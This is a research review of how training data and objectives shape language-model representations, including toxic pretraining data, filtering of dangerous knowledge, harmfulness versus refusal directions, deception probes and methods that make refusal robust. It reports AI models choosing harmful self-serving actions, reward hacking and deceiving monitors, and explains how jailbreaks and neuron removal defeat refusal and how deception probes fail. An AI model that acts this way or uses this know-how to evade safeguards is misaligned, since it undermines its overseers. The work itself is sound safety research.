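Rarity can also have a lasting effect on the directions a network uses. The last layer of a classifier has one output vector per class, and the network predicts the class whose vector best matches the current activations. With ten equally common classes and long training, the ten vectors end up as far apart as possible. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found an effect they call minority collapse. The vectors of rare classes move closer together as the imbalance grows, and beyond a certain ratio they become identical. The network then gives all the rare classes equal probability on any given image.

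They predicted it from a simplified model that treats each example's final activations as free variables of limited average length, then confirmed it in standard image classifiers. The imbalance needed can be extreme. In one network with seven common and three rare classes, the rare vectors merged when each common class had 5,000 images and each rare class had one. But damage also occurred at a ratio of 1,000 to 1. When the researchers kept five or six images of each rare class and added images only to the common classes, test accuracy on the rare classes fell.

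A short calculation shows why the vectors can merge completely at a finite ratio. Suppose two rare classes together make up a share π of the data and have the same output vector and the same activations. The network can move the two output vectors apart by a on each side and the activations by b on each side. This reduces the average loss by at most πab. If the training penalty on length has strength λ for both output vectors and activations, the move also adds a penalty of λ(a² + b²), which is at least 2λab. Separating the classes can therefore lower the sum of loss and penalty only if π is greater than 2λ, and below that frequency even a tiny separation raises it.

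This calculation doesn't depend on the width of the layer. Even if the network has spare dimensions, weight decay limits the total length of the vectors, and giving that length to the common classes reduces the loss more. In the experiments, stronger weight decay did cause collapse at lower ratios.

Giving the rare classes ten times the weight turns π into 10π, which can lift those classes back over the threshold. Fang and colleagues prove that, in their model, oversampling has the same effect as enlarging the rare classes. In real networks, oversampling moved the rare classes' vectors apart again. With an imbalance of 1,000 on pictures of clothing, it raised test accuracy on the rare classes from 20 to 57 per cent in one network, but only from 5.5 to 8.1 per cent in another. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best of four oversampling rates by test accuracy.

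The best rate was never 1,000, even though that rate fully balances the classes and should spread all ten vectors evenly. A network trained on the same six shirts thousands of times can learn a well-separated direction for shirts and still fail to recognise new ones.

### Whether language models have room to spare

The same theory predicts both minority collapse and the fading effect of loss weights, although the two seem contradictory. Loss weights affect the final solution when reducing one error increases another. In the example with three tasks and a network of width 4, a tenfold weight gave the rare task a second direction, leaving fewer for the common task. If each task had only four directions and the network had a width of 12, the network could represent every direction and the weight would change nothing. Without weight decay, Byrd and Lipton's networks could fit every training image,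 so they had no such trade-off. Fang and colleagues' networks had one because weight decay limited the length of their vectors.

Large language models face trade-offs throughout their initial training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on roughly 2 trillion tokens. By Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, it can memorise about 25 billion bits, or roughly an eightieth of a bit per token. It therefore can't memorise all its data, and it can't predict the data perfectly because the same opening words can continue in many ways. The resulting competition kept Gu and colleagues' models from learning biographies that would easily have fitted without the web text. We should expect loss weights to matter in these conditions.

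Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the image classifiers' case, since a large model can fit a few thousand examples exactly. But developers usually stop after a few passes through the data, while BERT took more than 100 to lose the effect of its loss weights. So loss weights probably still influence most fine-tuned models, though the influence depends on when training stops.

Even a lasting change in predictions does not necessarily mean that a model's features have changed. Suppose that the doses "5" and "50" are equally likely to follow some phrase, and a developer gives ten times the weight to errors where the right answer is "50". The best probability to assign to "50" rises from 50 to 91 per cent. A network can make this change by adjusting its output, without representing doses any better. If the developer instead gives the extra weight to errors on either number after the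 phrase, the best probability stays at 50 per cent. Any change in predictions then has to come from how accurately the network represents what distinguishes the phrase from others.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning can greatly change how a model behaves while leaving most of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after this stage of training. Between 4 and 31.5 per cent of the weights had changed, depending on the model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed 85 to 94 per cent.

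The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers, and the changes to a typical weight matrix affected almost every direction it could act on. Runs that differed only in their random seed changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60 per cent, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. Repeating the training while allowing only the weights that had changed the first time to change again produced nearly the same model.

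Reward itself may not be the reason so few weights change. Ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers changed only about 9 per cent of its weights. Training models on preferred and rejected answers unlike their own changed more than 90 per cent, even though Mukherjee and colleagues count this method as reinforcement learning. Training on text to which a model already assigns a high probability requires only small adjustments.

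Rounding then hides many small adjustments. These models store their weights in a 16-bit format that can't register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. If a weight is 0.1 and each step moves it by 0.000001, it takes about 400 steps in the same direction for the stored value to change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the pattern to this rounding and the low learning rates of reinforcement learning. It cites Shenfeld and colleagues' (2025) finding that the pattern disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) agrees that rounding exaggerates the pattern, but also finds that reinforcement learning has a real tendency to avoid changing the weights that contribute most to a matrix's dominant directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that the share of changed weights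 grows as training continues.

The share of weights that change is a poor measure of how much machinery a reward creates, because slightly changing a few weights can make an existing feature much stronger, and many tiny changes can leave every feature unchanged.

### New features or stronger old ones

Two studies from 2026 examined the features directly. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate worked solutions and rewarded the other for correct final answers. They then compared both copies with the original model using a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns one list of latents for several models, with a separate direction vector for each model. A latent belongs mainly to one model if its vector is long in that model and almost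 zero in the others.

In models of two sizes, imitation produced many latents of this kind and reinforcement learning produced few. The models trained with reinforcement learning mostly used latents they shared with the original model, but at different strengths. As in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, the training text could have caused the difference rather than the reward, because the imitation models trained on another model's solutions while the reinforcement learning models trained on their own.

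Shi, Han and colleagues also found that, after reinforcement learning, a small set of latents (50 in one model and 16 in the other) was more active on questions that only the rewarded model had answered correctly. Strengthening these latents in the original models corrected between 12.5 and 56 per cent of their errors on such questions. Any disturbance would be expected to correct some errors, because the original models had got all of these questions wrong. On a question with four options, switching at random to another option would give the right answer a third of the time. The largest gains are well above that and suggest that the original models already had much of what they needed to answer correctly.

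When a reward penalises two kinds of error at once, a model may learn to avoid mainly one of them. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters was rewarded only if its answer to a mathematics problem was correct and appeared inside a required marker. After 600 training steps, the share of answers inside the marker had risen from 9 to 53 per cent. The share of correct answers, with or without the marker, had risen only from 27.5 to 31 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

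The latents that became more active responded mainly to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Adding their directions to the original model's activations raised use of the marker to 60 per cent, so this part of the improvement required no new feature. Training first reduced the penalty in the easiest way, through greater use of the marker. A further 2,000 steps then raised the share of correct mathematical answers from 30 to 41 per cent.

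Du and colleagues used one sparse autoencoder for all stages of training, which makes the latents comparable across stages but leaves more than half of the variance in the activations unexplained. New features could lie in that unexplained part. They also examined 29 problems that a related mathematics model solved only after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved every one at least once. This also suggests that the abilities already existed, though with so many attempts a model can sometimes reach the right number by faulty reasoning.

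Neither study varied the size of the penalty, and with some algorithms a larger penalty would have made no difference. GRPO, Du and colleagues' main algorithm, compares several answers to the same question. In its standard form, it divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If a developer multiplies the penalty for every wrong answer about drug doses by ten, the division cancels the increase. To make doses matter more, the developer would have to include more questions about them, weight those questions after the division, or penalise some wrong answers more than others.

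### What a direct test would involve

Research on perception offers a closer parallel, because experimenters can change what a person gains from seeing something accurately. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, found that people adapt how they encode what they see to obtain more reward, even when another encoding would be more accurate. Artificial networks with limited information capacity did the same when trained on the same task, and brain scans showed that new goals changed how people represented the objects they saw. *Rational inattention in mice* sets out a related theory, in which an animal with limited sensory precision should divide it according to the rewards at stake. These results support the idea that penalties for errors can shape representations when capacity is scarce, but people and mice learn from rewards very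 differently from how a model learns from text.

None of these studies of language models raised the penalty for errors about one concept and measured how its representation changed. Byrd and Lipton varied the penalty but measured only predictions, while the studies of reinforcement learning measured features but kept the reward the same. Huang and colleagues' addition puzzle would be a good basis for an experiment that varies the penalty and measures the representation. Each pair of tokens has exactly one right answer, so a higher weight can't make the model favour one of several valid answers. Researchers also already know how to count the waves that a model uses to represent the numbers.

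They could hide the puzzle in ordinary text and train four versions of each model:

| Version | Different pairs | Times the model sees each pair | Loss weight on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 10 | 1 |
| Higher penalty | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| More repetition | 500 | 100 | 1 |
| More variety | 5,000 | 10 | 1 |

The last three versions give the puzzle the same total weight in the loss. If only that total matters, they should end up with the same number of waves. If the model with more variety has more waves than the other two, the number of different examples matters in its own right. If the higher penalty has less effect than repetition does, a likely reason is noise or forgetting between appearances.

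The researchers would need to repeat this in narrow and wide models and measure the waves at many points in training. In theory, the higher penalty will have a lasting effect in a narrow model, where the puzzle competes with ordinary text, and a weaker one in a wide model. They should also compare models that are equally accurate on unseen pairs, since the number of waves rises with that accuracy.

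A second stage could test the effect of reward. The researchers would copy one trained model and penalise wrong answers to the puzzle by 1 point in some copies and 10 points in others, using a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't rescale the rewards. The original model would have to get the puzzle right sometimes, because otherwise there would be no correct answers to reinforce.

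## How training data shapes a model's concept of harm

Developers seldom put a special loss weight on errors about harmful text, but they often change how much of it the training data contains. Many filter out hateful posts or instructions for weapons. This makes harm a rarer concept, so according to the utility formula the model gives it less capacity. That could make the model worse at avoiding abuse, if it needs a good representation of abuse to do so. A model can also represent harm well and still behave badly, so representation and behaviour need separate tests.

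### A toy transformer with one scarce source

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) first trained a four-layer transformer whose internal stream (the activations that pass from layer to layer) had only 4 dimensions. The training text came from three sources that used the same four symbols but followed different rules. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so the model had 12 features to represent in 4 dimensions. One source supplied less data than the others, and the researchers varied how much less.

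They defined the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j other than i

Here every direction v has length 1. Capacity depends on all the overlaps, whereas entanglement depends only on the worst one. Chess and Wales have an entanglement of 1 because their directions are opposite, so pushing the activation towards one pushes it away from the other. In the pentagon of five features, the entanglement is 0.81. With 12 directions in 4 dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than 0.43.

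Li and colleagues trained ten models on each mixture. Features from the sources with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the scarce source were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards that average as the source supplied more data. This matches what Elhage and colleagues found in toy networks, where rarer features had less room, but Li and colleagues used a transformer that predicts sequences.

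### Adding 4chan to the training data

The same researchers then trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on clean data from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and toxic data from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of C4 fixed at about 20 billion tokens and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, training two models at each step.

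To test how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head, using 8,960 statements that people had rated as toxic or not. When 4chan made up 25 per cent of the training data, the probes were on average about 0.9 percentage points more accurate than in the clean model. This small gain was uneven, and the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate. These heads matter most for steering, which selects the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their activations away from toxicity as the model generates text.

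The table compares clean models with models whose training data was 10 per cent 4chan. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering damages the model's general ability.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
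|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the other model. Weak steering raised the loss of both models by 0.03 and made the 4chan model the less toxic of the two on both sets. At a loss of about 2.85, however, the 4chan model was less toxic only on ToxiGen.

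Like steering, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, worked better after toxic pretraining. After DPO, toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the model pretrained with 10 per cent 4chan data. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers gave a much smaller difference, with 28.0 for the clean model and 25.8 for the 4chan model.

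The steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10 per cent, then more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The unsteered models kept getting more toxic up to a share of 20 per cent, so the extra 4chan text may have continued to make the models more likely to write abuse after it had largely stopped improving their representation of toxicity.

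The large differences are credible even with two models per setting, especially since they follow a trend across several shares of 4chan data. But two models are too few to establish whether the best share is 10 or 15 per cent, and after DPO the lowest ToxiGen score was at 15. The statistical test of probe accuracy compares the heads of two models, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

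Toxicity is also only one concept, and 4chan differs from C4 in slang, subject matter and tone. The probes can't simply have recognised forum slang, because a language model wrote the ToxiGen statements. But the researchers did not train a control model on the same amount of inoffensive forum text to test whether any informal text has a similar effect.

They also didn't measure entanglement in OLMo, and the losses in the table count against the idea that toxicity was less entangled in the 4chan model. If the direction for toxicity overlapped less with other features, steering along it should do less damage. Strong steering instead raised the loss by 0.61 in the 4chan model and by 0.28 in the clean one. This doesn't refute the idea, because the same nominal strength may shift activations further in one model than in the other. But the evidence that toxicity was easier to read and steer in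 the 4chan model is stronger than the evidence that it was less entangled.

### Clearer representations and safer behaviour

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, also found a drawback to training only on safe text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. For the others, they added refusal examples and harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, either from the start or after 20 or 60 per cent of training. Before any further training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt.

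A linear probe separated safe from unsafe text better when the researchers introduced the rewritten material earlier in training. The effect was strongest when they also inserted a special tag into harmful passages. But with ordinary sampling, the safest models began receiving the material after 20 or 60 per cent of training, so the clearest representation of harm did not produce the safest behaviour. Starting earlier also meant using more rewritten text in total, so the probe result may reflect quantity as well as timing.

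*IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes another way to reduce toxicity, which is to estimate which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppress their effect during training. The method reduced toxicity up to tenfold compared with ordinary training and up to threefold compared with methods such as DPO. This is consistent with the probe results of Li and colleagues, since a model can write less abuse without getting better at recognising it.

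### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is strongest when the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents. The models did no better than chance on biology questions when they judged each possible answer separately, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

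The filtered models' ignorance also persisted through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant science, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. The models could still answer the questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering had not removed their ability to read about the subject.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computation.

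Yet a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in an unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

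### Why recognition and ignorance need different data

These results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who made a model easier to control by adding the unwanted material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently. A model can't work out the steps for growing a particular virus just from knowing the words "grow" and "virus". Few documents give those steps, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. But a model that has never read a hateful post can still assemble an insult from ordinary words for groups of people and for contempt. Filtering hateful posts therefore leaves this ability largely in place and removes examples that would help the model tell abuse from harmless text.

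Rathi and Radford also offer an explanation for why their filtered models could still recognise medicine. Medical terms were almost absent from the training data, so the model only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This method doesn't work for toxicity, because most toxic sentences combine familiar tokens in unfamiliar ways.

But unfamiliarity gives a model only a coarse concept. Probes on the filtered models had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Such a model can refuse all medical questions, but it can't reliably answer questions about one branch of medicine while refusing those about another. A developer who wants a model to discuss vaccines but refuse to help make a virus more contagious would need to keep enough training text for the model to distinguish the two. The developer could remove the laboratory methods and keep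 documents that describe such work as dangerous. Sam and colleagues rewrote harmful pages in a similar way, though they didn't test this on dangerous science.

Training a model on text about a forbidden subject can improve its answers about that subject, even if the text is wrong. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on documents full of false biology to further lower their scores on dangerous biology questions, but the scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

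### Documents about how AI systems behave

Training data also contains stories, news and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied the amount of such text in the training of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action that would help an AI pursue its own goals. On the scenarios related to the added documents, the results before any further training were:

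| Training data | Harmful action chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% |
| Ordinary, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

The added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the data. Those about good behaviour reduced harmful choices even in scenarios that none of the documents covered, from 40 to 6 per cent, so adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones.

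After all the models had received the same assistant training, the one trained on extra documents about bad behaviour chose the harmful action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the behaviour easier to target later, as in the work of Li and colleagues. But other ways of adding such documents left a lasting increase in harmful choices, so the benefit is unreliable. The scenarios also measure which of two actions a model picks, and a model can learn to pick the right one without representing harm any better.

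Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a model can describe and endorse rules it rarely follows. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter cut this to 13 per cent. In conversation, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before.

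Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap when they trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when they later learned to do it, which the documents were meant to prevent. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can predictably add new associations but cannot easily override old ones, such as the link between cheating and other bad behaviour.

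### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model may refuse a request because it has detected harm, or only because it has learned to apologize in response to certain requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Earlier work had traced refusal largely to a single direction in a model's activations, and researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness.

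They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. When the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but its activations at the end of the formatting tokens resembled those for other accepted requests. The first position therefore mainly reflected harmfulness, and the second mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

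Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

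The second half of this test is weaker than the first because "No" is a typical refusal word, so steering towards refusal could produce it whatever the model had concluded about the request. A reader commenting on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, questioned whether such an answer counts as a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may produce refusal words rather than a decision to decline. The post also reports that directions for harmfulness vary more between categories of risk than directions for refusal do. The model may therefore have several concepts of harm, each dependent on its own training examples.

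The harmfulness signal can help detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, even when the model does not refuse them. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. On prompts that used persuasion against the model Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness signal also changed little after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests.

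Other attacks may still defeat such a detector. *HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins its answer. As a defence, it proposes fine-tuning that ties the two directions together, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

### Probes as monitors

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking, flattery, bias, security flaws in code and dangerous content such as bioweapons, and showed that changing the latents' activations changed what the model wrote. They warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, a latent that responds to a novel about a con artist doesn't necessarily indicate when the model itself is lying.

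More recent work trains probes to detect deception by the model itself. These probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites scores of 0.96 to 0.999 from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then explains why high scores can mislead. If a probe is trained only on situations where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is always also the expected answer, and the probe could learn to detect either one. Two probes that scored perfectly on new examples of this kind were then tested on the same trials, designed to show which of the two each probe had learned. One scored 0.986, and the other scored 0.080, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

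The best probe to use also depends on the type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe for all types improved the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type in hindsight improved it by 0.108. The wording of the instructions used to produce honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in performance. Probes also sometimes flagged honest answers and relied on irrelevant patterns.

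Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, addressed these problems with more varied data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of setting. Half contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on AI agents doing long computer tasks, and some of the agents had been told to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, filled in the answer "No" and read the probe. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another. The strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, and used much more computation.

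In a further test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. The transcripts looked alike, so a monitor that reads text could not have distinguished the lie from the honest denial. At a threshold fixed beforehand, a probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. Earlier probes had failed in this setting, which suggests a probe can fail because of its own training data rather than because the model lacks the representation.

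Even at this accuracy, the probe would raise many false alarms where lies are rare. If one denial in 1,000 is a lie, it flags about 30 honest denials for every lie it catches. The agents in the computer tasks also had explicit instructions for the side task, so the test doesn't show how well the probes detect deception that arises without instructions. The probes detect falsehoods rather than harm, so a truthful answer to a dangerous question should not trigger them.

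None of these monitoring studies varied how much text about deception was in the monitored model's training data. Repeating the 4chan experiment with such text would show whether training on more of it makes a model's deception easier to detect, or only makes the model more likely to deceive.

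## How few components refusal depends on and whether training can spread it

A model that recognises a harmful request can still comply if its mechanism for refusing fails. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews several studies that found that refusal in open models depends on a small share of their neurons or directions. Later fine-tuning or editing can damage those few parts, so researchers have begun to train models to keep refusing without them.

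### Why refusal might end up in few places

Safety training is short and comes late. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset and 16,000 harmless ones for most of the models in their own experiments. These models had already trained on trillions of tokens, so they had many features to reuse. In eight of the nine models, the first layer contributed to refusal, which the researchers take as a sign that concepts of harm come from earlier training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training mostly makes existing patterns of refusal more likely. If so, a few thousand examples only have to connect an existing concept of harm to an existing way of declining.

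The training objective also does almost nothing to favor a second copy of the mechanism. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99. Its loss on that choice is 0.01, so a backup could lower it by at most 0.01. If training sometimes switches the first mechanism off and the probability of refusing then falls to 0.05, the loss in those cases is 3.0, and a backup can remove nearly all of it.

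Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested how localised refusal is by adding it to a model rather than removing it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model into the version without safety training. They gave the hybrids 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. Copying the weights of all the neuron layers restored 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights restored 8, so for at least 31 prompts neither set was enough alone.

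The best block of four neuron layers restored only 13 refusals. Another block restored at most 7 by itself but added 16 when combined with the best one. Copying the last of the seven blocks lowered the total from 64 to 61. Refusal in this model is concentrated in one kind of layer, but no small block can produce most of it. Refusal could still be fragile if it depends on several blocks working together.

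### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Refusal can also be concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mainly changed models' predictions for those tokens. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. A model without safety training became about as safe as a trained one when it was made more likely to open with a stock refusal. If an answer begins some other way, safety training has done little to make the model return to refusing later on.

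Later work explains this by how the training signal is distributed across tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens receive a stronger signal because they influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that once an answer begins "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a model without safety training will probably finish the refusal. Training therefore has little loss to reduce on the later tokens and barely changes how the model predicts them.

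*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a strong signal of harmfulness inside models even deep into harmful answers, especially when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply. But ordinary safety training does not teach the model to act on that signal so late in an answer.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still places the decision early in the answer but no longer relies on an opening phrase. The model first writes an assessment of the request and then a decision, which controls the rest of the answer. The effect of training spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. The assessment gives the model more text in which to work out whether to refuse, although the answer still depends on one decision.

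### Suppressing the neurons that carry the signal

*NeuronGuard*, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), spreads refusal over more neurons while a developer fine-tunes a model for some other task. The method has four steps:

1. At each layer, train a linear probe to tell 750 harmful prompts from 750 harmless ones. Select the 5 per cent of neurons that count most towards "harmful".
2. Train the model to refuse harmful prompts, both normally and with the selected neurons set to zero. Add a penalty for any difference between the two outputs.
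3. When the update for safety conflicts with the update for the developer's task, remove the conflicting part from one of them, chosen at random.
4. After 200 training steps, train new probes and select neurons again, because other neurons may now carry the signal.

Gao and colleagues compared NeuronGuard with six other defences on versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they removed safety neurons after fine-tuning on a sentiment task, the undefended models gave unsafe answers to 81 to 89 per cent of harmful prompts. The best of the other defences reduced this to between 21 and 28 per cent, and NeuronGuard reduced it to between 2 and 4 per cent. With the neurons intact, each of five kinds of jailbreak succeeded against NeuronGuard at most 1 per cent of the time.

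Versions of the Llama model trained without some parts of the method show which parts matter:

| Training | Unsafe answers after neuron removal | Accuracy on the sentiment task |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89% | 93% |
| Refusal examples only | 71% | 92% |
| No penalty for different outputs | 78% | 89% |
| Neurons selected only once | 29% | 92% |
| Full method | 4% | 92% |

Training on refusal examples alone kept the success rate of jailbreaks to 11 per cent or less, but left the model almost as dependent on its safety neurons as before. Suppressing neurons without the penalty for different outputs was no better at reducing this dependence. Suppressing the usual neurons therefore does not always make others take over.

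How much accuracy the models lose depends on the task. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 65 to 62 per cent in Llama, from 65 to 58 in Qwen and from 68 to 66 in Falcon. Suppressing 25 per cent of the neurons instead of 5 lowered Llama's accuracy on the sentiment task to 84 per cent. Gao and colleagues measured task accuracy and unsafe answers, but not how often the models refused harmless requests.

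They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the method lowers an upper bound on the failure rate. But the proof assumes that an attack succeeds if it can exploit any one safety neuron. With five neurons, each exploitable with probability 1/2, an attack would succeed 97 per cent of the time. If the five could replace one another, an attack would have to exploit all of them and would succeed 3 per cent of the time. The experiments are better evidence, because the proof leaves out the redundancy that the method is meant to create.

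### Training a model to refuse in another way

A fail-closed lock stays shut when its power fails. Coalson and Hong (2026) apply the idea to refusal in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their method works with directions instead of neurons:

1. Find a direction in the activations that the model currently needs in order to refuse, and add it to a list.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along any direction on the list.
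3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts under this restriction. On 4,700 harmless prompts, lift the restriction and train the model to stay close to its original answers.
4. Repeat the process, for a total of ten rounds, then keep the version that fails least often on a separate set of prompts.

The list is the main difference from earlier methods. If training removed only the newest direction, the model could go back to an older one.

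Coalson and Hong tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters against six kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks had an average success rate of 28 per cent on the original models and 1.6 per cent after this training. After four other training methods, the average rates ranged from 2.1 to 11.1 per cent. The best of these methods, which disturbs a model's activations during training, was not significantly worse than the new one.

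The models' average accuracy on six tests of general ability hardly changed, falling from 63.4 to 62.9 per cent. But they became more cautious: the share they answered of 50 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones fell from 92 to 80 per cent on average, and from 72 to 46 per cent in Llama 2.

The researchers tested whether Llama 3 8B had learned to refuse in several ways. Removing all ten listed directions raised the share of harmful prompts it answered from 0 to only 1 per cent. In a version trained with only the newest direction removed each time, the share rose to 97 per cent. The ten directions differed in their effects. Only three could reduce the model's compliance with harmless requests below 10 per cent when added individually, and the last five were hardly active on harmful prompts. When the researchers searched the finished model for a new direction and removed it, the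 model answered 17 per cent of harmful prompts, so it still depended partly on a single direction, though much less than before.

Redundancy across directions also didn't always help a model refuse once its answer had begun with agreement. The training reduced the average failure rate in these cases from 50 to 22 per cent, but Llama 3 8B still failed more than 80 per cent of the time.

Coalson and Hong then removed increasing numbers of safety-related neurons. Three of the four original models reached a failure rate of at least 85 per cent while losing less than 8 per cent of their general accuracy. The retrained models lost about 19 per cent before any of them reached that failure rate. The researchers interpret this as evidence of redundancy, but the training may have moved refusal into neurons that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. That would still discourage misuse, because removing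 refusal would make the model less capable, but it could also make mistaken refusals harder to correct without damaging other abilities.

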